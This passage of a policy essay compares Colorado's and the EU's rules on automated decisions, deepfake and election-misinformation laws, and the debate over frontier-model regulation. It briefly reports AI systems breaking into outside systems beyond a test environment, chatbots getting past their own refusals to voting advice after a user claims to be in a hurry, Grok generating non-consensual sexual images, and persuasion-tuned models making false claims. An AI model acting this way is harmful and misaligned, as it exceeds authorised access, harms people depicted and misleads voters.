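Enforcement may be weak. Individuals can't sue under the act, and the legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that such a rule does little if nobody looks for violations.

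### The draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first formal draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. The draft would restore the old act's requirement, which legislators had dropped, that companies give the main reasons for a decision. Those reasons would have to be specific, so a company could cite "credit score and length of employment" but not "internal standards". If a landlord demanded a larger deposit because software had scored a tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, the landlord would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

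The draft would also require companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as a firm that builds a hiring product on someone else's model, to obtain any documentation the act requires from the original developer and pass it on to their customers. This wouldn't help the employer with the chatbot, because the act requires no documentation in that case.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, complained in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the draft went well beyond the statute. Law Week Colorado reported in *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* that the department had also asked the public to choose between two definitions of "materially influence". Fisher Phillips pointed out that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

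A revised draft followed on 6 October. It would have the state presume that a tool had influenced a decision if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who reads a résumé carefully and reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption.

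He is right that the presumption would cover some independent decisions. But only the employer knows how its recruiters used a score, which is why New York City's law is so hard to enforce. An employer could also rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Keeping such evidence would be a burden, but a fairly light one for an employer whose recruiters read the résumés.

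Crenshaw's complaint about data sources is stronger. Under the draft, companies would have to name each source of personal data and would be presumed to know where their vendors got it. An employer that rents a screening tool may have no way to find out which data broker supplied the vendor's supplier. The Chamber would let companies name only categories of source, such as "public records", but that would make it hard for someone to correct an error at its origin. The Chamber's fallback proposal, under which companies would name only the source that supplied them directly, might be a better compromise.

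At the public hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC also testified, and joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. The department has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but it kept the January start in the revised draft. The Chamber wants the rules to take effect at least twelve months after they are final.

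In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's pending suit could delay the new act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the act to take effect on 1 January.

### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's preventive duties are more detailed than Colorado's were, and most of them fall on the developer. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The employment uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and helping decide on promotion and dismissal.

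Before selling the résumé-screening model in the EU, the software firm would have to set up a risk-management process. The firm would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result, and repeat these steps for as long as the model was in use.

The data governance rules require training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will assess. The firm must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. If the hiring records came from a company that had rarely employed women, the firm would have to address any resulting bias before selling the tool, whereas an American employer sued over the same tool would have to address it after the sale.

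The firm has to design the tool so that a person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. The employer has to assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. The firm must also write technical documentation and make the tool keep logs automatically. For most Annex III uses, the firm checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

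The employer must follow the firm's instructions, monitor the tool and tell applicants about it. Ordinary private employers don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but public bodies must do so before they use most high-risk systems, and so must companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

A system on the list is exempt from these duties if it doesn't pose a significant risk. The Act gives four cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts applications by language would probably qualify. The résumé model would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how well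 someone will work. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but no exception for profiling.

The developer decides whether the exemption applies and has an obvious incentive to decide that it does, so it must document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplified the requirement but kept it, because legislators considered it crucial for public accountability.

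### Why the EU postponed its duties

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, so companies could be sure of the delay only about a month before the original date.

The Parliament and Council say the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that were to supervise the rules. The standards matter because the Act requires, for instance, "sufficiently representative" data without explaining how to measure it. European standards bodies were writing these details and were originally due to finish in April 2025. A company that followed the standards could presume that it complied. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which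 systems are high-risk.

The Commission had proposed starting the duties when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Legislators preferred a fixed date, which companies can plan around, but the same problem will return if the standards aren't ready by then.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a longer pause of two years. Civil society groups opposed the plans. That November, more than a hundred organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, described the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law as the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

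The omnibus does strengthen some protections. It bans AI systems for making intimate deepfakes. It also lets employers and other deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, a permission the Act previously gave only to developers of high-risk systems. That could help with the sort of missing data that undermined many of New York's audits. However, the delay leaves more old systems outside the rules, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly.

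### Why preventive duties stalled

Colorado's 2024 act was too broad. It exempted spreadsheets, calculators and databases unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but every system had to meet that test to be high-risk, so the exemption excluded almost nothing. A landlord with a simple scoring program could have had the same duty of care as a national bank. Supporters could reply that discrimination occurs in all eight areas the act covered and that civil rights law already applies to most of them. The 2026 act supports this reply, since legislators kept seven of the eight areas and removed the duties. They evidently objected more to the duties than to the number of decisions covered.

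The cost to small deployers is harder to judge because there are few figures. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly (2024) exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme, the impact assessments and the website statement, but only if they used the system as the developer intended and didn't train it on their own data. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what even the narrower rules would cost.

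When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost the developer of a €170,000 high-risk system €6,000 to €7,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. It expected deployers to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. That is a small expense for a bank, but a company that uses one tool to hire six people a year would pay around €1,000 per hire. Supporters answer that small companies can share the work, because a vendor can assess a tool once and pass the results to every customer. Shared results help in assessing the tool's design, but each employer still has to check how its own staff use it.

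Missing standards explain much of the delay in Europe but little of what happened in Colorado, where the state's act referred to existing frameworks such as NIST's. Companies in Europe had a fair complaint, because they would have had to build compliance systems without knowing what the standards would require. Supporters of the original date could reply that the EU Act's text had been public since 2024 and that companies helped to write the late standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies were therefore involved in the process that ran late as well as affected by it, though the membership figure doesn't show that they slowed it down.

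The vague terms in Colorado's act worried companies because the attorney general could sue to enforce them. "Reasonable care" has no fixed meaning for a hiring algorithm, and experts disagree about which measure of fairness to use. Defenders of the act could point out that courts have applied reasonable care to accidents for more than a century, and that the presumption gave companies a checklist. The replacement also has vague terms. Less than five months before it was due to take effect, Colorado was still asking the public what "materially influence" should mean. If legislators had mainly wanted clarity, they could have kept the impact assessments and specified how to do them.

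Politics probably mattered most in Colorado. The 2024 bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which left little time to settle disagreements. The governor had doubts from the start, industry opposed the act, and by April 2026 the federal government was opposing it in court. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original act in the Senate, also sponsored its replacement. A policy work group had already proposed a framework with many of the same elements, including combined notices for credit decisions, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*.

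The people these duties protect had much less influence. A company can estimate what an impact assessment will cost and hire a lobbyist to oppose it, while an applicant whom a biased tool will reject in 2027 doesn't yet know she has anything to lose. Groups such as EPIC advocate for people like her, but they had few concrete cases to cite, partly because the duties that would have uncovered such cases never took effect.

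## Rules on misinformation and synthetic media

Someone denied a job by a biased hiring tool has suffered a loss, even if she never learns why, but a fake video of a politician can mislead a million people without giving any of them a claim that a court would hear. Lawmakers have dealt with AI-made deception in four main ways, none of which depends on how much compute was used to train a model.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who has the duty | Main examples |
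|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and labels | Generating or publishing synthetic content | The tool's provider, and often the person who publishes | EU AI Act (Article 50), China's labelling measures, California SB 942 |
| Bans on specific content | Making or sharing a particular kind of fake | The person who posts it, the platform or the tool's provider | State election deepfake laws, the Take It Down Act, the EU's ban on intimate deepfakes |
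| Platform duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The platform or search engine | EU Digital Services Act |
| Liability for impersonation | Deceiving people with someone else's voice or identity | The person who did it | Robocall and voter suppression laws |

The cloned voice in the fourth test case could come under any of these rules except the Digital Services Act, because phone calls don't pass through a social media platform.

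### Marks and labels in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for providers of generative AI systems and for deployers, who use them. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that software can recognise them later. Deployers who make a deepfake must tell the audience with a label that people can see or hear. They must add this label even if the content already carries the provider's mark, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the European Commission's guidelines. Providers of chatbots must also make sure users know they are talking to AI.

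The guidelines treat content as a deepfake if its subject is plausibly real, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. This covers a film with a digitally de-aged actor but not a video of a dragon. Artistic works can disclose deepfakes discreetly. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a competent person has reviewed it beyond running a spell-check and someone takes editorial responsibility.

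In the fourth test case, the company behind the voice generator would have to mark the audio, and the person making the calls would have to include a spoken disclaimer. Someone who wants to fool voters will leave out the disclaimer, so Article 50 depends almost entirely on the hidden mark when users are dishonest.

A voluntary code, separate from the one for general-purpose models, sets out how to make that mark. According to DLA Piper (2026), no single technique yet produces marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as the Act requires. The code therefore calls for two layers on most content. One is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file showing where the content came from. The other is usually a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one layer,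 and text shorter than about 150 words, which includes most social media posts, needs no watermark.

Providers who sign must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge. By February 2027 these detectors must work with one another, so that a journalist checking a clip doesn't need to try every company's tool.

The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither xAI nor ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, was on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to mark their output, and must show regulators that their own methods are good enough. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3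 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is no enforcement record yet because the grace period has only just ended.

### China and California

Since 1 September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. Platforms must also check uploads. If the metadata show that a video is synthetic, the platform must label it as synthetic. If there are no metadata, the platform must label the video as possibly synthetic when the user declares it to be AI-made, and as suspected synthetic when the platform's own software finds traces of AI. The rules prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. A provider can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

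California's SB 942 is narrower, applying only to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covering images, video and audio but not text. The provider must include a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Legislators moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms starting in 2027 and for camera makers starting in 2028. The EU's law would cover a voice-cloning service with 50,000 users, but California's would not.

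### How well marks and labels work

A mark helps only if it survives until someone checks for it. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, as does much of the processing that platforms apply to uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with its provenance metadata intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to look for the notice. Watermarks are harder to remove than metadata, but researchers have repeatedly removed them from images with little visible damage. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer may also be able to switch the marking off. People can therefore infer very little from a missing mark, although a detected one is good evidence that content is synthetic.

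The alternative is to look for traces of AI in the content. People are poor at this. A 2024 review of 56 studies by Diel and colleagues put average human accuracy at about 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Software does much worse outside the laboratory than in it. When Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, a standard measure of accuracy was roughly half what it had been on older benchmarks. The EU's code leaves this kind of detection optional for now because, as Paul Weiss notes, the available tools don't meet the Act's quality requirements.

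Even a good deepfake detector would wrongly flag many real videos on a large platform. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 uploaded videos are deepfakes, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the real ones. It will flag 90 deepfakes and 495 real videos, so about 85 percent of the flagged videos will be real.

Labels also have a modest effect on belief. In experiments published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false, but the effect was a third as large as that of labelling it "false". Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most of those told by a label that AI wrote the arguments believed it, but the arguments persuaded them as much as they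 persuaded everyone else.

Neither result is very surprising, because a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true. For a fake recording of a real person, knowing how it was made is nearly the same as knowing whether it is true, so labels should be more useful there than on text. I don't expect them to help much where the harm doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of a harm that labels do not prevent. In early 2026, French authorities began investigating images in which Grok, xAI's model, had digitally undressed women and teenagers. Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* points out that the problem was a failure to remove illegal content, which a label would not have fixed.

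### Election deepfakes and free speech

More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections, but there are no federal rules. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka sees no consensus emerging among the states. California passed two of the most ambitious laws in September 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who distributed it.

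Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both. Elon Musk had reposted the video, and his company X joined the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the state argued that such deepfakes were lies that caused "specific tangible harms" and that the First Amendment did not protect them.

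A federal court struck down AB 2655 on different grounds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from holding platforms responsible for what their users post. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) states that the California law violated Section 230, which pre-empted it. Judge John Mendez therefore did not have to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The case was on appeal in March 2026.

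Section 230 was a weaker argument against AB 2839, because that law also applied to the people who posted the content. Judge Mendez suspended most of it in October 2024 on free-speech grounds and struck it down in August 2025. In the earlier ruling, he accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections but thought the law covered far too much. It required even parody to carry a disclaimer, in letters so large that the text would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

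A law that requires only a disclaimer may also be unconstitutional. Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. In September 2026, a federal judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, siding with a political action committee accused of breaking it (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

These laws are vulnerable because the First Amendment protects many false statements and protects political speech most strongly. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Judges can usually identify a less restrictive option, such as letting the candidate reply. Supporters answer that a reply comes too late if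 the fake appears the night before the vote. That is a good argument for a law covering only the last few days of a campaign, but California's applied for 120 days.

### Intimate deepfakes

When classmates share a sexual deepfake of a teenager, explaining that it is fake does not undo the harm, because the teenager is humiliated whether or not anyone believes it. Such images also contribute little to public debate, and a legislature can define them narrowly by requiring an identifiable person, intimate content and a lack of consent. Several state supreme courts had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images for similar reasons.

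Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform rules. Section 230 does not pose the obstacle it did in California, because Congress can add to its own earlier laws.

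The removal duty is the part of the act most open to a free-speech challenge. Platforms risk a penalty for keeping an unlawful image but very little for deleting a lawful one, and the act has no specific punishment for false requests. Digital rights groups warned that people would use the duty to take down journalism and legal pornography.

The EU went after the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. Cooley describes two ways in which a provider can break the rule:

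- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the prohibited purpose. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark synthetic content.

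An ordinary image generator is therefore legal if it has good filters and its provider fixes them when users get around them, but illegal if it has no filters. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted requires safeguards to suit how a provider releases the system, including open-source releases. The second route doesn't apply if users must first make significant technical changes, so the provider of an open model probably isn't responsible if someone retrains it to undress people, though the person who retrains it would be.

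The legislators argued that the ban was a justified limit on free expression because it was narrowly tailored. It excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, medical uses, and edits such as changing the background of an existing intimate picture, but it covers any edit that exposes more of the person's body. Unlike the Take It Down Act, which applies when someone publishes an image or threatens to, the EU's ban can apply before anyone shares one.

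### Platforms with 45 million users

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The act lists marking deepfakes as one possible step. They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

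For misinformation, the number of users is a better trigger than training compute, because a falsehood does more damage the more people see it. But the act doesn't make lawful falsehoods illegal. A platform can comply by showing that it assessed the risk and responded sensibly, even if many false videos remain. These duties largely don't cover a fake recording that spreads through private messages or on a service with 40 million users.

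The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and restricted data access for researchers, not for failing to control false content. The act may still be most useful for requiring this kind of transparency, since outsiders need data from platforms to find out how far a deepfake has spread.

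### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for one of Biden's rivals, had arranged it. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the magician told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and about a dollar's worth of ElevenLabs' software.

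The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against faking caller ID, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle its own case. The Commission also ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under an existing robocall law, so callers generally need prior consent to use one.

New Hampshire brought criminal charges against Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. They also argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that his name was not in the message.

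None of these laws was written for AI, and regulators could have imposed the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. That is an advantage, because such laws don't go out of date when the technology changes. But they only work when authorities can identify and punish the person responsible. Investigators traced these calls within weeks through phone company records, and Kramer was an American who admitted what he had done. A foreign government that posted the same recording anonymously would have had little to fear. The penalties also came long after the vote.

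### When chatbots get elections wrong

These rules all assume that somebody used AI to deceive, but a chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of the chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

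More worryingly, 5.9 percent of answers had errors that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

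Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had used its developer interface for part of their work. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the two interfaces and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

In its own test, NPR also posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, often just a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01 percent of Claude conversations in the US in one week of September. That figure suggests that such requests are rare on Claude,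 but it isn't relevant to the wrong deadlines.

Other tests found more errors, partly because they set harder tasks or counted incomplete answers:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), September 2026 | General voting questions in English | 29% incomplete, inaccurate or outdated |
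| Forum AI, May 2026 | Questions about elections | Nearly 36% with a factual error |

In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The Forum AI figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county and found that ChatGPT had invented a Senate race in Missouri. The errors often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

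Chatbots have probably improved. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a test from early 2024, experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate, though the questions were different. A fair assessment would also compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise use. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be delighted if students using a search engine did that well.

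Hardly any of the rules in this section would apply to a chatbot that gave a user the wrong voter registration deadline. The EU's duty to label text on public matters does not cover a reply that only one user sees. Election deepfake laws concern fake depictions of people, and voter suppression laws generally require intent. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because the provider of a chatbot that qualified as a very large search engine would have to assess the chatbot's effect on elections. The European Parliament and Council anticipated this and gave the Commission power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems that qualify as, or form part of, very large platforms or search engines.

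### How much AI has affected elections

The best evidence from 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections, suggests that AI-made falsehoods mattered much less than feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them, some of which were campaign material or satire. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that any had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major votes.

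This fits older research on misinformation, which found that a small group of committed partisans sees most of the false content and already agrees with it. If the audience limits the effect of misinformation, making more falsehoods, or more realistic ones, doesn't increase that effect much.

The evidence is limited because researchers can count viral posts but not private messages or phone calls, and they can't rerun an election without the deepfake to see whether a close result would have changed. Meta also had an interest in the answer. Most importantly, the evidence is two years old. Fake video has become cheaper and more convincing since then, and CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that American campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for the 2026 midterms.

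### Persuasion and the compute threshold

Chatbots may persuade voters more effectively than fake videos do. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters won't choose to debate a campaign's chatbot.

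Compute-based law bears on misinformation and synthetic media through the Code of Practice's rules on "harmful manipulation". Developers of models above the EU's 10^25 threshold must address that risk, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

A compute threshold makes some sense for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, since a slight political slant in one of them could matter more than any single deepfake. Finding such a slant takes a lot of testing. During the 2024 campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected over 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

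The threshold is much less suited to models built to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that extra training for persuasion and the instructions given to a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. After persuasion training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Meta used about 7×10^23 operations to train the Llama model (estimated with the 6ND formula), a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

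The AI Act could apply to a small model of this kind through its ban on systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies regardless of training compute, but only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator would have to show that shifting voters' opinions by a few points met that standard, and no court has yet ruled on whether it could.

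## Whether the two kinds of rule compete

Since 2023, critics of laws aimed at the most powerful models have argued that lawmakers who worry about future catastrophes neglect the people AI already harms. The dispute has become more concrete in the United States because the federal government has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws, and each attempt has treated the two kinds of rule differently.

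### The displacement argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and left out harm companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, the taking of data on a massive scale and the spread of synthetic media.

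As an argument about regulation, their complaint has four steps:

1. Lawmakers, regulators and journalists have limited time and money.
2. Warnings of catastrophe use up some of both.
3. Without those warnings, that time and money would go to present harms.
4. Present harms are certain and catastrophe is speculative, so the public loses by the exchange.

The EU and Colorado have assigned few staff to enforcing their laws, so capacity is clearly limited. The claim that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is much less certain, and researchers have tested part of it.

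*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

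The experiments are good evidence about the public, but the argument is mainly about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't use that time for tenant screening. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of coverage might do.

The legislative record gives some evidence about institutions, and most of it counts against displacement. President Biden's 2023 order covered both kinds of harm. California's rules on automated hiring took effect in the same week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and Illinois passed its frontier law two years after its law on AI in employment. Europe and Colorado are harder cases. The EU began applying its duties for general-purpose models on time but postponed those for high-risk uses, and Colorado dropped its duty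 to prevent discrimination just as other states were passing frontier laws. But the causes were late standards and opposition from business and the federal government, and there is little sign that concern about pandemics had made legislators less interested in discrimination.

It seems more plausible that a legislature that wants to do something about AI will choose a frontier law over a law on consequential decisions because it is easier to pass, however worried its members are about catastrophe. A frontier law imposes costs on perhaps ten companies, while a law on consequential decisions imposes them on every bank, landlord and large employer in the state.

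The last step, comparing the value of the two kinds of work, depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a law reduced the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people by 1 in 10,000. It would save 100 lives a year on average, which would justify a lot of regulators' time. If the reduction were 1 in 100 million, the law would save an average of one life a century. Some of the danger is less speculative than it was in 2023, since models have now broken into real companies' systems.

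Gebru and her co-authors did not object to regulating developers. They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data, and they held whoever builds and deploys a tool responsible for its safety. These duties would come from concern about present harm and would apply to developers regardless of how much compute they used.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more technical objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, can be an ordinary email asking someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to. A developer who wanted a model to refuse every request for a phishing email would have to make it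 refuse to write emails at all.

They conclude that a developer can't make a model both useful and impossible to misuse, so most defences belong outside the model, in email filters and similar protections. Karvonen and Marks's experiment with realistic prompts strongly supports this conclusion for hiring.

The argument is weaker where the later defences are poor. Mail providers can block millions of phishing messages a day, and one that gets through usually does limited damage. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but if one order gets past them and someone releases a virus, the remaining defences are hospitals and vaccines. Refusing to give detailed help with making a virus more contagious also turns away fewer people with innocent reasons than refusing to help with an email.

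The law's requirements also matter. SB 1047 would have required developers to decide before release whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, a judgement Narayanan and Kapoor think a developer can't make from the model alone. SB 53's disclosure duties could be useful even if safety depends entirely on context, because outsiders would learn something about that context.

Anthropic's 2026 incidents show why where the danger lies doesn't settle who should have the duty. The Claude models that broke into outside systems would have harmed nobody in a properly sealed test environment, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But no deployer or customer was involved, and only the developer could have prevented the break-ins. A law that applied only to organisations using AI on the public would therefore not have covered them.

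### Harms that nobody can undo

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) sets out the main argument for acting before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is available, and the abilities spread as others copy, steal or reproduce the model. If the resulting harm is also irreversible, a regulator has to act before release, when only the developer has the model. The law then needs a trigger that the developer can check at that stage, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

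A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument is therefore strongest for open models, stolen weights and attacks that would succeed within days.

Smaller models can also cause irreversible harm, such as intimate deepfakes and fake recordings on the eve of an election. The EU's ban on tools for making intimate deepfakes has no compute threshold. The need to act early is a reason to regulate developers, but it justifies a compute threshold only if the danger rises with compute.

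### Separate layers

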